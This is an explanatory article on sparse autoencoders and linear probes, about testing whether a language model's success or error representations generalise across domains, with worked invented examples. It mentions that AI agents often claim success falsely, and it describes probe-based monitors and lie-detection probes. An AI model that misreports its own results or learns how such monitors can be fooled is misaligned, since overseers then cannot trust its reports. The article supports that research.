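# Feature splitting and absorption in tests for domain-general success features

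## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that a success feature is general

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break the internal activity of another network, usually a large language model, into parts, called latents, that a person can inspect. An SAE may have thousands or millions of latents, but only a few are active on any one word. The passages on which a given latent is active often have something obvious in common, such as a famous bridge or a mistake in a computer program.

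Some latents seem to track whether things have gone well or badly, firing on bugs, correct answers or finished tasks. A latent that fires whenever a Python program crashes may represent a general notion of failure, or it may represent only Python crash reports. Telling which requires testing the latent across domains, which are kinds of task with their own vocabulary and format, such as Python code, arithmetic or web navigation. A latent is domain-general if it represents the same concept, and the model uses it in the same way, in domains that differ in surface form.

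Many papers use the word "feature" for both a latent and the concept it represents, which makes it hard to state the question of whether a success feature is general. Nobody disputes that the latent exists as a numbered component of the autoencoder, but the claim that it represents a particular concept is a hypothesis that can be wrong.

### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Much research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) uses activation vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

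Two hypotheses motivate SAEs. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions in the space of activation vectors. If $d$ is a vector of length one in the direction for "bug", then the dot product $d \cdot x$ measures how much "bug" the activation vector $x$ contains. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can use directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles, so that a space of a few thousand dimensions holds many more than a few thousand concepts, with a little interference between them. An individual entry of $x$ then need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

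Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a production model of the company Anthropic. Their SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{enc}_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$, $b^{enc}_i$ is a constant, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from whatever is active:

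$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Each latent has a decoder direction $W^{dec}_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent has the constant −2. On a token where the dot product with its encoder vector is 3.5, the latent fires at 1.5, and the SAE adds 1.5 times the decoder direction. On another token the dot product is 1.8, the sum is −0.2, and the latent is inactive. The direction may well be partly present on that second token, since the latent is inactive whenever the dot product doesn't exceed the encoder's threshold, which is 2 here.

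Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{dec}_i\|\,\right]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that the SAE uses few latents at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The second term includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise avoid the penalty without increasing sparsity, by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector huge. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active latents.

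The dictionary size, or width, of an SAE is its number of latents $F$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, usually written 1M, 4M and 34M. L0 was below 300 in all three, which is under 0.03 percent of the latents in the smallest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. A concept could also lie in the unexplained variance, which is up to 35 percent of the total.

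The SAE loss measures how sparse and accurate a reconstruction is, and researchers hope that the latents that do well on it are also meaningful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a limiting case where this hope fails. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space, but it would tell us nothing about the structure of the model. Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but the case shows why a low loss is not enough to establish that a latent matches a concept.

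### Scoring a latent as a detector

A more direct check is to treat the latent as a detector and measure its recall and precision. Recall is the share of true cases on which the latent fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on true cases.

In an invented set of 200 pieces of worked material, 100 contain a mistake, of which 50 are Python programs with a bug and 50 are wrong sums. The candidate latent fires on 60 of the 200, and 54 of those 60 contain a mistake. Its precision is 54/60, or 90 percent, and its recall is 54/100, or 54 percent. If 48 of the 54 are Python bugs and 6 are wrong sums, recall is 96 percent in Python and 12 percent in arithmetic. The pooled recall of 54 percent is far from the figure for either domain, and the high precision does not reveal the gap between them.

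The latent's recall in arithmetic may be only 12 percent because the model does not represent wrong sums at this layer, or because the model represents them but this latent misses them. A dense probe can help distinguish these cases. It is a linear classifier trained on the full activation vector $x$, without an SAE. From labelled examples it learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it predicts "mistake" whenever $w \cdot x + b$ is positive. Suppose that a dense probe, trained on other labelled examples from both domains, catches 47 of the 50 Python bugs and 46 of the 50 wrong sums, with few false alarms. Then the activations contain the information, and the low recall in arithmetic is due to the latent. It doesn't follow that one direction serves both domains, since a probe trained on both can add two unrelated directions together. A probe will also use anything else that separates the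 labels, such as the length of the answer.

A k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only $k$ latents, falls between the two. In *SAEBench*, a widely used set of SAE tests, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compare each latent's average activity on positive and negative examples, then train the classifier on the $k$ latents whose average differs most. With $k = 1$, this amounts to finding the single best latent for the concept. In the invented example, that latent catches 54 of the 100 mistakes. With $k = 2$, adding a second latent that fires on wrong sums might raise recall above 90 percent.

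Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured jumps of this kind in a real dictionary, an SAE with about 65,000 latents trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy rose from 76.3 percent with one latent to 80.0 percent with five on a suite of 113 labelled datasets, and from 72.2 to 85.2 percent on an older suite of five datasets. The dictionary may have divided one concept among several latents, or the model may never have represented the concept as a single thing, and probe accuracy alone doesn't show which. Chanin's example of the second case is "is the letter L", which a model might represent separately as "is a capital L" and "is a lower-case l". The label "mistake" could easily cover several separate concepts in the same way.

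*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests how well SAE latents can detect concepts under favorable conditions. Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a language model, so the paper uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. It scores each latent against the known direction it matches best, using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while dense probes on the same activations averaged 0.974. The probes had some advantage because they learned from labels and the SAEs did not. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so a latent's hits and misses depend partly on the L0 that the researcher chose. The directions were linear by construction, which is the case SAEs are designed for. If latents miss true cases even there,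 a miss in a real model is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### The code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published their results on Claude 3 Sonnet, including the example that made claims about general error features well known. Latent 1013764 in their smallest dictionary, written 1M/1013764, seemed to respond to errors in code. They set about ruling out narrower descriptions one at a time.

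The first test used a short Python function that should add two arguments, `left` and `right`, but returns `left + rihgt`. The latent fired almost continuously from the misspelled variable onward. To check whether it was specific to Python, the researchers wrote the same bug in C and in Scheme, whose syntax looks very little like Python's, and the latent fired in both. It could still have been a detector of misspellings, so they tried an ordinary English request to simplify some walking directions that included the words "turn rihgt", and the latent did not fire.

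Two further Python examples were evidence against the remaining possibility, that the latent represented typos in code. The latent fired on a division by zero and on a call to repeat a message −1 times. In a large body of text, the researchers found that it also fired on array overflows, writes to a null pointer, attempts to add a string to an integer, assertions such as `1==2`, and programs that exited with an error code. They concluded that the latent represented "a broad variety of errors in code".

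Templeton and colleagues also tested what the latent does when it fires, using steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value as the model runs. At every token, they split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term, changed the latent's value in the reconstruction, and left the error term unchanged. When the prompt contained correct code and the latent was set to three times its highest observed value, the model produced an error message anyway. When the prompt contained the misspelled function and the latent was set to minus five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of `add(1, 2)`, which is what the program would have printed without the bug. When that prompt also ended with an extra Python input marker, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. Templeton and colleagues call this last result delicate because it depended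 on the details of the prompt.

The results of steering in both directions are good evidence that the decoder direction has something to do with whether Sonnet predicted a failure. For code errors, a simpler steering vector, made from the difference between a few buggy and bug-free examples, did not usefully change behaviour, though the researchers add that such vectors might do as well or better with more examples. Both steering values used for the latent lie outside the range it showed on ordinary text. The encoder also cannot output a negative number, so the −5 setting subtracts the decoder direction, which never happens in normal operation. The experiment therefore shows the effect of strong steering along this direction, but not how much the latent affects behaviour at its usual strength.

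The cross-language comparison for the code error latent changed the language but kept the same misspelled word, and the reported steering examples are Python sessions. The paper gives no recall figure for this latent, and says that recall was difficult to measure in general because it is hard to produce unbiased examples of an abstract concept. A model graded how well firings matched the description for four other latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but the paper reports no such grades for this one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online reply, objects that a latent is more than its strongest examples, and asserts that the code error latent fires on many things that are not code errors. It gives no count, so the assertion is only a reason to measure the latent's precision.

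More importantly here, the reported tests were limited to programs, apart from a typo in English, which an error detector for code should not be expected to respond to. The paper reports no test on a wrong sum in a sentence, a false statement about geography or an agent that books the wrong flight, any of which would have tested generality across domains. It also reports no matching latent for success, and an inactive error latent is not the same as a representation that the work is correct.

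Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown that the latent covers all code errors, and they suspected that there were many latents for different kinds of error. They also noted that the other code latents they examined carried over from Python to related languages such as Java but not to distant ones such as Haskell. The code error latent was the only concrete exception they had found. So the best-known example of a general error feature was claimed to generalize only across several languages within one domain, and it was unusual even among code latents.

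### Why generality matters for models trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer may use many environments at once, each with its own tasks and scoring rule. In a coding environment, success means that the unit tests pass. In a mathematics environment, it means that the final number matches a stored answer, and in a shopping environment, it means that the right item is in the basket.

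A model trained this way could have separate representations of "tests passed", "answer matches" and "item in basket". These would show that it distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones in each environment, which it must do to perform the tasks at all. One shared representation of "the task succeeded" would show that the model had abstracted from the three scoring rules, which have almost nothing in common on the surface. That representation might also be active in a fourth environment that training never included, and a monitor built on it might still work there. There is little reason to expect either with three narrow representations.

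Neither finding would show that the model pursues success as a goal. To predict the next line of a terminal session, a model has to represent whether the program failed, and it might use that representation only to report a result to the user or to decide when to stop. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about latents for dangerous AI, which became active when users asked Sonnet about itself. They note that this does not imply that the model has malicious goals, since a model may use the concept merely to explain that it is harmless. Evidence about goals would have to come from how the representation affects the model's choice of actions.

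### Two opposite mistakes

Someone who studies a candidate success latent can go wrong in two directions.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary splits a concept across several latents where a smaller one uses a single latent. A researcher who finds separate latents for passing tests, correct sums and completed purchases may therefore wrongly conclude that the model has no general notion of success. Feature absorption has a similar effect, since a general latent fails to activate on some of its cases when a more specific latent carries the general direction there.

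The opposite mistake is to take a narrow cue for a shared concept. A latent may fire at the end of successful coding, arithmetic and shopping runs, and the researcher calls it "task succeeded" when it is really responding to the word "done". A latent may also merge several distinct concepts that are correlated. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace this merging to dictionaries that are too narrow. An automated label, a short description that a language model writes from examples on which the latent fires, can then make the mixture sound like a single abstract idea.

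Changing a dictionary's width to correct one mistake can introduce the other. A wider dictionary can separate merged concepts, but it can also split a single concept into several latents. A narrower one combines them again, whether or not they represent the same concept. No width is neutral between the hypotheses of one general success feature and several domain-specific ones, so a researcher who finds one success latent, or a dozen, in a single dictionary does not yet know how much of that number comes from the model.

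## Stating the claim and looking for a shared direction without a dictionary

A latent can be general for one meaning of "success" and useless for another. Four meanings come up in research on language models: no errors in the text the model is reading, a correct answer from the model itself, a completed task, and a high reward.

A single run can count as a success under some of these four concepts and a failure under others. Suppose a user gives a coding agent a function that has a bug, asks whether it has one, and wants a corrected version saved to disk if it does. The agent identifies the right line and explains the mistake accurately, but the folder is read-only, so it can't save the corrected file. A scoring program then checks the agent's message for the line number and gives full marks. The text contains an error, the answer is correct, the task is unfinished and the reward is high.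 Anyone who labels this run "success" or "failure" has chosen one of the four concepts, perhaps without noticing.

The code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is about errors in text, since the bug was already in the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also studies the text being read, and explicitly separates that question from whether the model's output is correct. For finished tasks, the difficulty is that agents often announce success whether or not they have achieved it. In one test in *Claim Laundering* (2026), every record contains a claim of success, true or false. Linear probes on the hidden states still told the cases apart with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is backwards.) *From Actions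 to Understanding* (2026) takes its success labels from the reward at each step of an agent's run, and a probe trained on such labels should count the read-only folder as a success.

A probe can also pick up how likely the model is to succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from activations before the model has written any of its answer. Such a probe may be detecting how hard the question is, since there is no answer yet whose correctness it could detect. Someone who wants a detector of actual success should therefore compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

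### Why a dense probe comes first

A dense probe doesn't depend on a dictionary's width, sparsity or training run, and it can use the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Testing whether a probe transfers between domains is a useful check before examining the dictionary. If a probe trained on Python runs also separates good from bad in arithmetic, then some direction in the activations works for both, and a dictionary with only a Python latent and an arithmetic latent may have split it. If the probe fails on arithmetic, there is not yet evidence of a shared linear direction that the dictionary could have split. The narrow latents may then describe the model accurately, though the probe may have missed a shared direction.

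### The cross-domain matrix

The researcher first chooses one meaning of success and labels every domain by it, then trains one probe per domain and tests each probe on every domain, which gives a square matrix of scores. No question should appear in both training and test data, or the probe can score well by recognising the question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) splits its data by task for this reason. It also runs the procedure on shuffled labels and on random noise, where any score well above 0.5 would reveal a leak.

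It is worth adding a row for held-out domains, in which each probe trains on every domain except the one it will face. An invented matrix of AUROC scores might look like this:

| Probe trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Web navigation | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| The other two domains | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

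The diagonal comes first because it shows whether each domain has a linear signal, and a probe cannot transfer to a domain without one. All three domains have one. Python and arithmetic also share something, so separate latents for them may be a result of feature splitting. Web navigation has its own signal, at 0.90 on the diagonal, but probes trained on the other domains hardly detect it.

Answer formats should match across tests, because a change of format can look like a change of concept. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took a direction from short multiple-choice answers and used it to choose among five free-form answers to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. Accuracy was 35.3 percent with the direction and 36.0 percent without it. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7 percent. They attribute the poor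 result to the difference in format. This is plausible, but the questions also changed, and they did not test whether matching the formats would help.

Probe results also depend on which token is read. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and got 0.74 at the last token of the response but 0.92 at the token that holds the answer. A domain with long responses could therefore appear to have little signal only because the researcher read the wrong token. The best layer varies too. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple factual statements became readable in early to middle layers and that of arithmetic much later, so a matrix from a single layer may put one domain at a disadvantage.

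AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks answers, but a monitor also needs a threshold. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six tasks and applied them to a seventh with their default threshold. On average, the probes accepted 34 percent of the wrong answers and only 52 percent of the right ones. Some of these errors may come from the threshold rather than the direction, so such results are weaker evidence against a shared direction than a low AUROC.

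### What cosines between probes can add

Researchers often also compare the probes' weight vectors, using the cosine $w_A \cdot w_B / (\|w_A\|\,\|w_B\|)$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Azizian and colleagues describe cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, which can mislead. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.02. But activations do not use all their dimensions equally. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so 0.15 could easily be chance, while 0.4 would be hard to dismiss as chance.

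A low cosine can also be an artefact. Where the activations hardly vary, a probe's weights have almost no effect on its scores, yet they count fully in the cosine. Ying and colleagues correct for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

In their experiments, this measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in cross-domain AUROC, and the plain cosine for 56 percent. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes with highly correlated scores rank the examples in nearly the same order, so the measure unsurprisingly predicts transfer well. The measure explains why the plain cosine misleads, but it adds little independent evidence of a shared concept, since two probes that use the same surface cue will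 also have correlated scores.

### Does correctness have one direction?

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues had four models answer questions from ten datasets and trained probes to detect wrong answers. The probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers called the truthfulness information "skill-specific", challenging earlier papers that had suggested language models represent truth in a universal way.

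In June 2025, Azizian and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation, using seven datasets and three models, with another language model judging each answer. Probes trained on any one of three factual question datasets also worked on the other two, but transfer to and from the biology and mathematics datasets was poor. Most cosines between probe directions were below 0.5, though the cosine was above 0.7 for the two trivia datasets that transferred well. They then trained probes with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which did not hurt performance. For most pairs of tasks, the activation vector entries that the two probes still used overlapped by less than 15 percent.

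The small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because two sparse probes for the same direction could have few entries in common. The overlap counts entries of the raw activation vector, which need not correspond to any concept, and when several entries carry similar information, the penalty may keep a different one in each run. A better control would be the overlap between two probes trained on different halves of the same dataset.

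In an October 2026 paper, Armstrong and colleagues reject the idea of a single universal direction for correctness, although the paper's title suggests that they support it. They average the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over fifty questions, then score a new answer by its dot product with that average. On school science questions, choosing answers by this score gave a small Qwen model an accuracy of 61.1 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The direction also helped with history questions. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it added only 5 to 13 percentage points for the three smallest models, while a direction from TruthfulQA's own examples added 38 to 45. No two of the paper's three task directions had a cosine above 0.31 in any of the five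 models tested. The paper shows that there is a direction for correctness within a type of task, which Azizian and colleagues would not dispute.

Their failed transfer to HellaSwag, where the model picks the most natural way to continue a passage, is weak evidence against a shared direction. The science direction lowered the score by 11 to 27 points, but for two of the three models, a direction from HellaSwag's own examples also did worse than the baseline.

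Other work provides good evidence that probes transfer between closely related datasets. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that correctness probes transfer between two coding benchmarks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports the same for two mathematics datasets, but its probe is non-linear, so the result does not establish a common direction. Neither paper tests transfer to another domain.

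Studies disagree about whether training a probe on several domains at once helps it work on a new one. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially every time. A probe with sixteen specialised parts did no better. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question-answering datasets. When probes were trained on several datasets and tested on one that was left out, they scored between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models but barely improved for three older GPT-2 models.

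These results are compatible. Cho and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers, while Azizian and colleagues judged what the models wrote. Cho and colleagues also tested transfer only among general, scientific and common-sense questions, whereas the tests by Azizian and colleagues extended to arithmetic and biomedicine. A shared direction for questions of fact would fit both sets of results. Neither group tested code or agents, so neither set supports a direction that covers both passing unit tests and completing shopping tasks.

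Ying and colleagues make the strongest claim for a general direction. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), and probes for each kind worked well on the others in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude from this that general directions exist alongside specific ones.

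That last step isn't justified, because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on, and such a probe scores well whether the domains share one direction or each have their own. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all their tasks, and it did about as well as one made by adding up the separate weight vectors. They took this as a sign that the directions were unrelated. Ying and colleagues allow that a universal direction might be a blend of specific ones, partly because steering along it did not improve the model's answers.

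### What changes when the model has to judge

Poulis and colleagues show that conclusions about generality can depend on the prompt, even when the statements are the same. They wrote nine tasks of increasing difficulty, six about which cities are in which countries and three about arithmetic. In one condition, the model only read a statement. In another, the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct.

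Without the question, a probe trained on one-step sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities at layer 25 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but a probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly. With the question, the one-step probe scored 1.0 and the two-step probe scored 0.96. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) had already found that asking a version of GPT-4o a question first makes probes more data-efficient and better at generalising, although they tested generalisation only on content moderation.

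Asking the model for a verdict may cause it to compute one that it otherwise wouldn't. It may also add a cue, because the model is about to answer yes or no and a probe could detect the upcoming "yes". In either case, the finding is about a model that was asked to judge. A success latent meant to work while an agent does its task also needs a matrix from unprompted runs.

Even with the question, a probe trained on statements that count two cities scored only 0.57 on statements that count five, while a native probe scored 0.82. The two tasks share a subject, wording and concept of truth. If two web tasks differ as much in difficulty, a failure to transfer between them need not mean that they involve separate concepts of success. Poulis and colleagues note that harder statements are also longer, so length may partly explain the poor transfer.

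### How a failed transfer can hide a shared direction

If each domain has its own strong cue and all domains share a weaker one, a probe trained on one domain will rely mostly on that domain's strong cue.

Probes trained on different domains can have a low cosine and transfer poorly even when the domains share a direction. Suppose that in every domain the average activations for right and wrong answers differ by 1 along a shared direction $g$ and by 3 along a direction specific to that domain, with all these directions at right angles and noise of standard deviation 1 throughout. A probe trained on domain A points along $g + 3a$, and one trained on domain B points along $g + 3b$, so their cosine is 1/10. Along the first probe, the averages for right and wrong answers in domain B differ by only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. A difference of $\delta$ gives an AUROC of $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where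 $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probe scores 0.59 on domain B. Most people would call that a failure, even though $g$ is present in both domains.

The table compares this case with one where the domains share nothing, yet are equally easy for their own probes. Probes trained on several domains weight each domain equally.

| Probe trained on | AUROC with no shared direction | AUROC with a weak shared direction |
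|---|---|---|
| The tested domain | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One other domain | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Six other domains | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Forty other domains | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Seven domains, including the tested one | 0.80 | 0.86 |

A fall from 0.99 to 0.67 is substantial, so a result like that of Azizian and colleagues with six training tasks does not rule out a weak shared direction. Joint training that includes the tested domain does little to distinguish a weak shared direction from none. To tell them apart, the researcher can add training domains and check whether the held-out score rises. Real cues will not be this independent, but the trend is easy to measure. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than forty datasets produced probes that generalised well, as expected if there is a weak shared direction.

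If $g$ exists, a latent that points along it would score 0.76 in every domain. It would be a mediocre but general detector, and no single-domain probe would have revealed it. So a candidate latent is worth testing directly even if the matrix fails.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) finds signs of topic-specific features that correlate with truth within one topic. It recommends training on equal numbers of statements from each topic to reduce these features' influence on the general direction.

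### How a successful transfer can come from a shared cue

*Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies about geography, science or history in a small Qwen model and tested each on the other two subjects. All six scores were 1.000. However, the lies in all three subjects were produced with the same prompt template, so the probes could have scored well by detecting the template. The score for transfer from geography to science was also at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, where wording is probably easier to detect than an abstract notion of deception. *Rift* suggests a stricter test that trains a probe on one format of deception and tests it on another.

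Matching formats removes one reason a probe might fail to transfer, but the shared format can itself cause the probe to transfer. It is safest to run the matrix twice, first with matched formats and then with a format the probe has never seen.

Building cases where a suspected cue and the label disagree also helps. Poulis and colleagues did this with negation. In layers 4 to 10, a probe that was nearly perfect on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on statements that a city is *not* in some country, meaning it got almost every pair backwards. A probe that merely failed to transfer would have scored about 0.5. In those layers the probe was responding to a mixture of truth and sentence form, which testing only on other positive statements would not have revealed.

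Another control is to build the same matrix from the text alone. *Claim Laundering* reports that a text-only classifier scored 0.59 on long descriptions of phone screens, while probes on the hidden states scored 0.77 to 0.80, so the probes used information that this classifier missed. The same probes scored only 0.63 on real phone screens after training on synthetic ones. If a text-only classifier transfers as well as the activation probe, the wording is enough to explain the transfer, and completion cues such as "done" are an obvious possible cause.

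## Measuring whether one error concept has been split among several latents

A dictionary can have separate latents for Python exceptions, arithmetic slips and failed tool calls even when the model represents all three as errors. SAE training makes this split likely, but counting the latents does not show whether it has happened.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "feature splitting" to a 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. In that paper, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, which fired on letters, on digits and on base64 that encoded ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might arrive at the model's true features, though later work gives reasons to doubt this. If they were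 right, three error latents in a wide dictionary would suggest that the model has three error concepts.

### Why a larger dictionary divides a concept

Suppose every error adds a direction $g$ to the activation vector, and each kind of error also adds half of its own direction. An exception then adds $g + \tfrac{1}{2}e$, an arithmetic slip adds $g + \tfrac{1}{2}a$, and a failed tool call adds $g + \tfrac{1}{2}t$. The four directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and the three kinds of error are equally common. The table compares three ways for an SAE to reconstruct these three sums.

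| Latents for errors | Squared error per case | Active latents per case | Total activity per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, along the average of the three kinds | 0.17 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Three, one for each kind | 0 | 1 | 1.12 |
| One for $g$ and three for $e$, $a$ and $t$ | 0 | 2 | 1.50 |

With room for only one error latent, the SAE does best with a decoder direction close to $g$. With room for three, it can remove the remaining reconstruction error without making more latents active at once. Keeping a general latent alongside the specific ones would be the most informative arrangement for a person, but it reconstructs no better than the specific latents alone and incurs a larger sparsity penalty. So the general latent disappears from the wide dictionary, although $g$ is present in all these activation vectors. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives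 the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. The dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general, even though the model might use that concept.

A specialised latent lowers the loss only on tokens where it fires, so frequent variants of a concept tend to get their own latents first. If an SAE's training text has many Python error messages and few agent transcripts, the SAE may split exceptions among a dozen latents and have none for failed tool calls. That imbalance would reflect the training text and might not reflect how the model organises errors.

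*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the effect more generally. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another latent is also active. A "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent would break this rule, since every labrador is a dog, but a separate latent for each breed would satisfy it. With unlimited latents, the division can continue until every direction in the data has its own latent. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that models lack hierarchies of concepts.

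The derivation covers an idealised SAE whose encoder can find the best activity for every token. Dorrell also checked a real SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. On code, some pairs broke the rule. A latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text fired inside nested indentation in code, always together with a more general whitespace latent. Researchers studying error latents in code or agent transcripts should therefore check that the SAE's training data included such material.

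The loss can favour splitting a feature even when the feature has no finer structure. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tested this on artificial data with two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two, for every sparsity penalty weight up to about 7.

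### The k-sparse splitting test

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, count splits with k-sparse probes. Their task was to identify the first letter of a token, for which correct labels are easy to produce. They used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. For a concept such as "starts with L", the test goes as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
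2. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, starting with $k = 1$.
3. Fit an ordinary linear classifier on those latents and compute its F1 on held-out tokens.
4. Raise $k$ by one and repeat, up to 15.
5. Count a split when the extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

The penalised classifier is probably better for this purpose than SAEBench's ranking, which scores each latent separately. That ranking could put two latents for the same Python exceptions at the top, and the second would add little to F1. A researcher who stopped adding latents at that point would miss the latent for arithmetic slips further down the list.

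In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at the model's first layer (layer 0), Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L. Latent 7112 fired on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital. F1 rose clearly when the classifier could use both, while for the letter N it stayed roughly constant. The rise was between 0.05 and 0.1 in cases like L, and the researchers chose the threshold of 0.03 after looking at such cases. They don't think this kind of split is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and a pair may be more useful than one.

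Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splits in sparser SAEs. This fits the mechanism above, because having one latent that covers both "starts with L" and "is a capital" helps more when few latents can be active at once.

An error concept can go through the same test. In an invented test set of 1,200 steps, 300 contain an error: 100 exceptions, 100 arithmetic slips and 100 failed tool calls. Three latents catch 95, 90 and 85 of these respectively, each with three false alarms. A fourth catches two more errors and adds one false alarm. If the classifier predicts an error whenever one of its latents fires, the results are:

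| Number of latents $k$ | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 | Rise in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 3 | 0.477 | |
| 2 | 185 | 6 | 0.754 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 270 | 9 | 0.933 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 272 | 10 | 0.935 | 0.002 |

The second and third latents count and the fourth does not, so the test reports an error concept divided among three latents.

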